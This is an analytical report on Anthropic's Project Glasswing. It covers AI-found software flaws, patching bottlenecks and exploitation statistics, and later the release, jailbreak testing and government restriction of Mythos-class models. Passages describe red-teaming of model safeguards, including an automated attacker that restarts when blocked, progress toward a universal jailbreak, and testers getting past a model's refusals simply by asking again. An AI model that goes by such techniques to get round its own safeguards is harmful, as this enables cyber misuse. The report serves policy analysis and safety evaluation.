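Maintainers are one bottleneck, and the capacity to check and report flaws is another. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 6,009 as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Somebody had already reported some of the other 4,100 or so, but Anthropic says that it and the firms lack the capacity to report many of the flaws they have confirmed. Anthropic named human checking as the main limit on its work when it announced OSS Scanner in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

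OSS Scanner avoids this limit by sending the model's reports directly to projects that ask for them, so the maintainers have to check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only to projects that can already keep up with verified serious reports, and acknowledges that many cannot.

Daniel Stenberg's experience with curl shows how much work checking AI-generated vulnerability reports may take. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Poireault (2026) writes that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November. Of the 34 he had gone through, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were real but of low severity, and nine still needed a decision. Curl is unusually well audited, so other projects may get better results, but a volunteer still has to read every report to find the valid ones.

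### Disagreements about the count

Anthropic's critics say these results fall far short of the launch publicity. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Garrity's latest analysis for VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 repairs, 15 of them after early September.

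That last figure comes from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of individual findings. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over about the same period, from 421 to 629. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic reveals a flaw's details there only after its disclosure window closes, usually some weeks after a patch. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German check of VulnCheck's analysis, concludes that part of the criticism holds up and part relies on a reading that Anthropic's figures don't support. The claim that repairs have stalled seems to rely on such a reading.

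Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. This definition does not support VulnCheck's further claim that the ledger's 1,654 duplicates are evidence that other people found the flaws first. Duplicates make up almost a quarter of the ledger's 7,349 entries, so the headline figure of 37,966 possible flaws probably includes thousands more duplicates.

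Maintainers seem to have received many of these duplicates. Poireault writes that by early October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. The dashboard's November figure is 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

Garrity's point about severity is better supported. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may sometimes play down flaws in their own code, but they also know which parts of it an attacker can reach. Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings are real should also be read with care, because it includes flaws that somebody had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix.

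The ledger partly answers Schneier. For each finding it lists a hash, a long code that a computer calculates from the finding's details. When Anthropic publishes the details, anybody can recalculate the hash and check that the company has not changed them. A matching hash shows that Anthropic had the finding when it listed the hash, but not that the flaw was dangerous or that anybody installed a patch. The ledger also covers only about a fifth of the possible open-source flaws and none of those that partners found in their own products.

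### From a patch to a power station

A released patch may take a long time to reach the organisations that need it. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would let an attacker run a convincing fake copy of a bank's website. The library's maintainers have fixed it, but wolfSSL often runs inside equipment such as routers and industrial controllers. The manufacturer has to build the new version into its own software before the owner can install it. If the manufacturer has gone out of business or stopped supporting the product, the patch may never arrive.

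Anthropic has also found flaws in software that infrastructure operators use more directly. Its dashboard lists one in open62541, a library that lets industrial machines exchange data, and another in DHIS2, which many countries use to manage health records and statistics. But the dashboard cannot show how many factories or clinics have updated their software.

Operators have good reasons to patch slowly. A water company cannot restart the computer that controls its pumps whenever a patch comes out, because the pumps may have to run all day. It usually needs the supplier's approval, a test on spare equipment and a planned shutdown first. A hospital has a similar problem with a scanner that patients need every day. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a December article about operational technology (the computers that run physical equipment), says operators of control systems have never been able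 to patch as fast as attackers work. It recommends taking those systems off the open internet and putting them behind a single, well-managed entry point.

Advice to disconnect industrial control systems from the internet would help many operators more than another list of flaws. Ampyx Cyber cites a count of 134,000 such systems that anyone can reach online. Disconnecting one protects it against flaws that nobody has found yet, and the operator doesn't have to wait for a supplier to release a fix.

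Even this takes staff and money that many operators lack. US state authorities told the National Association of State Chief Information Officers that they needed more funding, personnel and federal support to protect water, energy and healthcare (Jones, 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*). The problem extends beyond the public sector. In October, Infosecurity Magazine reported a Moody's finding that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. Early access does not shorten that period unless somebody also helps operators install the patches.

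### Were the partners' own products the right place to start?

One great advantage of starting with the partners was that they could fix what they found. Apple, for example, can patch the iPhone without having to persuade a volunteer to do it. The partners' products also reach billions of people, often through automatic updates. Large software companies were therefore a sensible choice if the aim was to get as many fixes installed as possible from a few months of early access.

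However, these companies already had some of the world's best security teams and could have found many of the flaws with public models. A regional hospital's records system may have had no such attention, so each hour of searching there might have revealed easier and more dangerous flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first group had not represented power, water and healthcare well. The makers of those industries' software would have been good early partners because they can patch the code and help customers install the update.

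Anthropic's mass scan of open-source projects is harder to defend than its choice of partners. The scan had found more than 20,000 possible flaws before Anthropic had enough reviewers to check them or maintainers had time to fix them. Anthropic could have spent more on repairs from the start, although knowing about the flaws is better than waiting for an attacker to find them. In June it said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and in August it said it was helping two joint repair efforts, Akrites and Gold Eagle.

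Other organisations have put repairs first. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that a programme at Red Hat, an IBM subsidiary, had fixed 400 flaws by early October. That is slightly fewer than the 421 patches on Anthropic's dashboard a month earlier, although the flaws may differ in difficulty and importance.

### What happened to attacks

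Independent data show no large increase in newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) counts 495 flaws that attackers were first seen using in those six months, slightly more than half of the 884 that its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) counts for all of 2025. Attackers exploited about 200 of the 495 within 31 days of publication, and VulnCheck (2026) describes this early exploitation as steady.

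ThreatCluster's *Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities Before CVE Publication in 2026*, which summarises VulnCheck's figures, reports that attackers had used about 23% of the exploited flaws on or before the day the flaw entered the public catalogue, down from 29% in 2025. But the share was also about 23% in 2024, so the drop may be ordinary variation.

Other measures conflict. Rapid7, a security company, found that confirmed exploited flaws fell from 45 in the second quarter of 2025 to 40 in the same quarter of 2026, even though the number of newly published serious flaws doubled. Yet its press release about the same quarter said that newly exploited flaws had risen by up to 40%. The two figures evidently measure different things. The previous year had been bad, with exploitation of new serious flaws rising from 71 cases to 146 in 2025 (Rapid7, 2026).

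Project Glasswing does not deserve credit for the calm spring. It began in April, and by late May maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws. Few attackers are likely to have had a comparable model by then anyway. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that in the first half of the year attackers mostly used AI to support existing methods.

Attacks got much worse in the autumn, according to government and company reports compiled by Ampyx Cyber. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which shut systems down or broke into them. Microsoft found that a group aligned with China had used an AI attack tool to try logins at more than 2,250 organisations, making 2,900 attempts a minute. On 30 November CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, including at critical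 infrastructure. Reuters surveyed 16 firms that respond to attacks, advise on them or insure against them, and most had seen breaches rise by 30% to 100% in October.

These attackers mostly exploited exposed passwords, missing login checks and badly configured systems, so they did not need new flaws. The partners' patches could not fix most of these problems. The attackers worked faster and against more targets than before, but the British centre said their tools ran on cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones, and gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. The rise in attacks therefore doesn't show that the partners' repairs were useless, but it suggests that the most common danger in 2026 was different from the one Project Glasswing addressed.

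By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all those published this year, and attackers had used two of them. If attackers had used them at the 1.4% rate for flaws in general, they would have used about six. VulnCheck considers this a reason to doubt that the flaws were dangerous. They might be less useful to attackers than Anthropic implied, but successful patching would also produce a low number, and many of the flaws are recent. VulnCheck's business is telling customers which flaws they can safely ignore, so it has some interest in the first explanation.

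### What would count as success

Anthropic wrote in August that early access gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available or reached malicious actors. By that standard, early access succeeds if partners and maintainers patch most of the serious flaws, and users install the patches, before others have similar models. In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model nearly matched Mythos at writing exploits. A few weeks later, maintainers had patched 629 of the open-source flaws they knew about, or 12%, and people had yet to check tens of thousands of possible flaws. The open-source part of the project has so far failed to meet the standard, although each patch still helps.

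Judging whether early access made the partners' own products safer requires knowing what share of serious flaws the partners had fixed by October and how many customers were running the repaired versions. Anthropic has not given these figures, but it already surveys its partners and could ask them. An outside auditor could check a sample of the answers without publishing details that would help an attacker.

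Even a high share would not show how much early access contributed, because the partners might have found the same flaws with a public model and the same budget. Anthropic could test this by running a public model on the same older versions of the code and counting how many of the flaws it misses. Mozilla's results come closest to such a comparison, but they involve two different versions of Firefox, and Mozilla may have searched the later one harder.

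Anthropic created something close to a comparison group for attacks when it gave early access to about 50 organisations in April and about 150 more in June. Researchers could compare how often attackers exploited previously unknown flaws in the two groups' products, and in those of similar companies that never joined. The groups differ in many ways, and such attacks are rare, so the comparison would need several years of data. It would still be better evidence than a count of flaws found, which rises even if nobody is safer.

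## When does a limited release end, and who decides?

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public. This did not fully end the limited release, because the public version blocked the hacking skills that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, and only approved partners got a version without those blocks. Anthropic had set the condition for the public release itself, and it also decided when that condition was met. Three days after the release, the US government overruled Anthropic. Rivals were also already building models that would make the restriction matter less.

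### Anthropic's condition

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent people from misusing such models and possibly causing severe harm. It still hoped for a general release "in the near future". On 2 June it wrote that it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop" the safeguards it needed. A week later Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and called its safeguards "now robust enough for a general release".

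Anthropic can hardly have built the safeguards in seven days. In the month before the launch, it moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards. Outside testers spent the last few weeks before the launch attacking them, so a working version must have existed by about 2 June. Anthropic was probably waiting for test results. If so, its statement on 2 June gave partners and governments a poor idea of how close the release was.

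Anthropic had also lowered one of its aims. On 2 June it said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, since defenders and attackers make many of the same requests. Fable 5's safeguards were strong but imprecise, because Anthropic accepted overly broad blocking to release the model safely and soon. This was a sensible shortcut, because blocking nearly everything that looks like hacking is much easier than telling defenders from attackers.

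Most users lost little from this, since the older model took over in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's early data. Security professionals lost much more. For them the limited release had barely changed, because Claude Mythos 5 went only to organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic promised a broader access programme "soon", but Axios found no clear timeline for it, and security teams had to wait until October.

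A general release also takes computing power, which Anthropic did not include in its published condition. Fable 5 cost less than half as much per token as Mythos Preview. Even so, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks and then charge extra until the company had enough capacity.

### The tests behind the launch

Anthropic and its testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. A bug bounty produced none in over 1,000 hours, and outside red teams had found none on long tasks. But testers at Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a brief first round. This is the most worrying result, because a skilled team with more time might have succeeded.

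Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent all universal jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can catch attackers before they use one on a large scale. That aim is reasonable, but it makes the condition depend on Anthropic's monitoring as well as its filters. The bounty tested only the filters.

A thousand hours is about half a year's full-time work for one person. If, for example, Fable 5 had 200 million users and one in 100,000 spent an hour trying to break it, they would spend 2,000 hours in total, twice as long as the bounty. Anthropic says that all the testing before launch, including work by the US government and AISI, took thousands of hours. The public could match that quickly, although most of these people would be less skilled than a professional red team.

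Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could send up to 400 messages per task and start over or go back whenever the model blocked it. Fable 5 resisted it better than earlier public models. But most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and one of the earlier models had no blocking cyber safeguards. Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on harder and more realistic tasks.

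Nobody outside Anthropic could check before the launch whether the condition had been met, because Anthropic had never published a threshold, such as how many hours of attack the safeguards had to withstand or how much help a successful attacker could get. Testing the safeguards became much easier once the model was public and anybody could attack it, as Amazon's researchers did within days. But an outsider who broke the safeguards still could not show that Anthropic should have waited, because Anthropic had not said how serious a break would justify waiting.

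Anthropic later drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, which could supply the missing pass mark. For example, a developer could promise to withhold a model until independent teams had attacked it for 5,000 hours without finding a jailbreak above level 2. The developer would have to publish the promise before it knew the results.

In its statement on the government's directive, Anthropic described the goal differently, saying that the safeguards made Fable's risks "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". This standard is easier to check than "robust enough" because testers can compare models, but it changes as other companies release new ones. If another company released an equally capable model with no safeguards, Anthropic could remove Fable's safeguards and still meet the standard.

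### How quickly rivals caught up

In early June 2026, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI arguably already had one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. In AISI's test of a 32-step attack on a corporate network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, one fewer than Mythos Preview. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed out on 13 May that anyone could use GPT-5.5.

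The two models were less equal than those scores suggest. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's analysis also found that Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits. By July, however, OpenAI led on at least one measure. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks.

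A rival that keeps control of its model does limited damage to the restriction, because it can block dangerous requests as Anthropic does. Criminals benefit only if its safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's. Downloadable models are a bigger problem. AISI found that refusals hardly hindered its tests of recent ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again.

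Downloadable models are also cheap to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, released in June, was the best downloadable model AISI had tested. It did about as well as models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and matched one from almost seven months earlier on long attacks. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

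Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, concluded that the gap between controlled models and freely available ones was shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which has an interest in how people see that gap, but the conclusion follows from AISI's figures. However, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the best closed American models, and behind even Opus 4.8, the public model that handled the requests Fable 5 blocked. So in June, Fable's safeguards were still keeping attackers from capabilities they could not get by downloading a model.

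AISI warned that its result did not predict whether downloadable models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. By October one downloadable model, GLM-5.3, had come close. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that it matches the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the date of the estimate gives mid-March to mid-April, about when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Counting from GLM-5.3's release would give a somewhat earlier date. This lag is no shorter than the one AISI measured in July, but the two organisations used different tests, and a sudden jump by the leading models makes other models look further behind for a while.

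Anthropic's forecast has held up fairly well. If anything, competitors caught up slightly sooner than it predicted, since OpenAI had already done so on some tests before Anthropic made the forecast, and a downloadable model came close after about four months. It is less clear whether "many" companies have such models, because the first six months ended only on 2 December and the best evidence covers just OpenAI and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

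### Why a restriction loses value

A restriction protects people only from attackers who can't get a similar model elsewhere, while the defenders it shuts out go without the model for as long as it lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers would do 100 units of harm a month with an unrestricted model if none of them had an equivalent, and that defenders without access could have used it to prevent 30.

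| Share of attackers with an equivalent model | Harm the restriction prevents | Harm from shutting out defenders | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 70% | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 90% | 10 | 30 | −20 |

In this example, the developer should end the restriction once 70% of attackers have an equivalent model. The right time may be sooner, because a hospital without the model is worse off when its attackers have an equivalent. It could also be later, because a nearly equal model is not an equivalent, and the most dangerous attackers may be the hardest to supply with one. A general release with blocking is a middle option, since it gives defenders some of the benefit without giving attackers everything.

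Epoch AI gave an example of the change on 29 October. Its researchers took security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users, and had GLM-5.3 work out how to attack the flaws. The model produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit, and each needed only one click from the victim. In April, Anthropic had worried that Mythos Preview could do much the same with published Linux flaws. By October, withholding Mythos no longer prevented criminals from carrying out this kind of attack.

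Anthropic may still have reason to keep some restrictions. Newer models are more capable than Mythos Preview, and attackers may not be able to download anything similar for another six months or so. The argument for restriction therefore applies to each new model and gets weaker for older ones.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing. He gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber skills and to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models".

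Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether an unfinished model counts as covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", chosen together with officials. A limited release would therefore come between government testing and a public launch. The order turns what Anthropic did on its own in April into a recommended procedure in which the government gets access first.

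If attackers can download a similar model after about six and a half months, a month of government access takes up roughly a seventh of the time that defenders have. The government could reduce this loss by vetting partners during that month, so that they can start as soon as it ends.

The order also addressed some of the gaps in the first Glasswing group. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches.

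Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as permission for a mandatory licensing system. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that this clause ended talk of an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves American medicines, but adds that the classified test is exactly what a mandatory system would need. Just Security points out that Trump could not lawfully have created a permit system by executive order anyway without relying on an existing law or a new one from Congress.

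### The directive of 12 June

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used export controls instead. It sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

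Anthropic complied but objected to the recall of a widely used model over one narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everybody would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is right if the standard was that a model must have no jailbreaks, because every model has some. But the government had not stated its standard, so neither Anthropic nor its critics could tell what would have met it.

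Export controls are also a poor fit for the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in their use and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. Nationality barely predicts whether someone will misuse a model. As written, the directive would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital.

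On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reports that the letter did not mention any change for Fable 5. Mythos 5, the version without cyber safeguards, therefore returned first, which fits the logic of a limited release because the government knew who would be using it. Bove reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change on X.

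DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late June that parts of the NSA had also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits. At the time, the administration was still in a dispute with Anthropic over whether the company was a supply chain risk. Three weeks earlier, Trump had put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models were dangerous enough to count as "covered". Losing access to one of the best of these models probably made the agency's work harder.

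When the controls ended, Anthropic announced that it would give the government more early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and quickly report serious jailbreaks. It did not say whether officials had demanded these commitments in return for lifting the controls. It also asked for laws that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### GPT-5.6 and "de facto" licensing

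OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not want the government to control access this way permanently.

Project Glasswing was limited in April because its developer thought the model was too dangerous for the public, whereas OpenAI was ready to launch its model in June but the government was not. Accounts differ on who chose OpenAI's partners. RANE, a risk intelligence company, describes them as vetted by the federal government, but OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration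 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

The episode changed how people understood the directive against Anthropic. The administration had been fighting with the company since February, so the directive could have been a punishment. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the request to OpenAI as answering whether the government was singling Anthropic out. It answers that only partly, because OpenAI received a request and lost less than two weeks, while Anthropic received an order and had to withdraw models that customers were already using.

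Think tanks on the right and left reached the same conclusion about the system as a whole. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress used nearly the same words. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center's piece, also wrote the October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, so those two pieces represent one opinion.

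OpenAI could legally have refused the request, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the request was harder to refuse because it came two weeks after the same government had taken a competitor's best models off the market. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of June and July, since two companies needed government approval to sell a model. The arrangement lacked some useful parts of a real licensing system, such as published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal.

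Less is known about how the system has worked since then. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remained unknown in October, including which models the framework covers, who can see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to foreign grid operators and cyber agencies hoping for early access. Because the framework is secret, outsiders also cannot tell whether a developer that limits a release chose to do so.

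### Should the developer decide?

The developer knows the model best and can act fastest. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without waiting for a law, when few people outside the company knew what the model could do. A developer can also change a filter much faster than an agency can write a rule.

A developer that restricts a model loses sales for as long as the restriction lasts, and it also decides when to end the restriction. Anthropic may well have been right to launch on 9 June, but if it was wrong, no outsider had both the evidence to show that beforehand and a clear legal power to prevent the launch. A careful developer also can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar model without safeguards, and once that happens, the careful developer is mostly restricting its own customers.

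### Should the government decide?

A government can apply the same rule to every developer in its territory. Its intelligence agencies may also know which attackers already have a similar model, something a company would struggle to find out. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

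Officials who can delay a product can demand something for letting it through. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned in May that demands that at first serve the public could become restrictions on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly giving early access to the Republican National Committee before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that either has happened. But when the government gives no reasons, nobody can tell a real security decision from a political one. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after the release.

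Congress could fix much of this. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic, and it wants the president to have a clear but temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose each use, the developer could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn it. Appeals would need to be fast, since a ruling after six months would come too late to matter.

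No American law can recall a Chinese model once people have downloaded it. RANE argues that the government's limits threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, but not by restoring developers' control over published weights. A government can give defenders some time by restricting a model, but it should be very reluctant to keep the restriction after a downloadable equivalent appears.

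### Should an independent body decide?

An independent body would have no commercial or electoral stake in the decision. It could publish the pass mark before testing and report the result even if the developer objected. AISI is part of the British government, but its work on Fable 5 shows what outside testers can add. It made progress towards a universal jailbreak, while a much longer bug bounty had not found one.

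A body without legal authority can only advise, and it sees only what the developer agrees to show it. If Congress gives it authority, it becomes a regulator, and politicians will appoint its leaders and set its budget. American agencies often take more than a year to make a rule, which is longer than Mythos Preview stayed ahead. On a Lawfare podcast in May, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed a voluntary alternative in which CAISI would test models before release. That would be faster, but it would leave the final decision with the developer.

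In the most promising arrangement, the developer would propose a release and publish in advance the condition the model had to meet. Independent testers would report whether the model had met it. The government could block the release for a short fixed period if it gave reasons that a court could review. This would have helped in June, because Anthropic would have had to state its condition before the launch and the government would have had to explain its objection to Fable 5.

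Giving each restriction an expiry date would also help. A developer might restrict a model for six months, then have to show that attackers still had nothing similar before extending the restriction. Otherwise the restriction could last simply because nobody had reconsidered it, and a small hospital might still be waiting for approval after criminals had downloaded an equivalent model.
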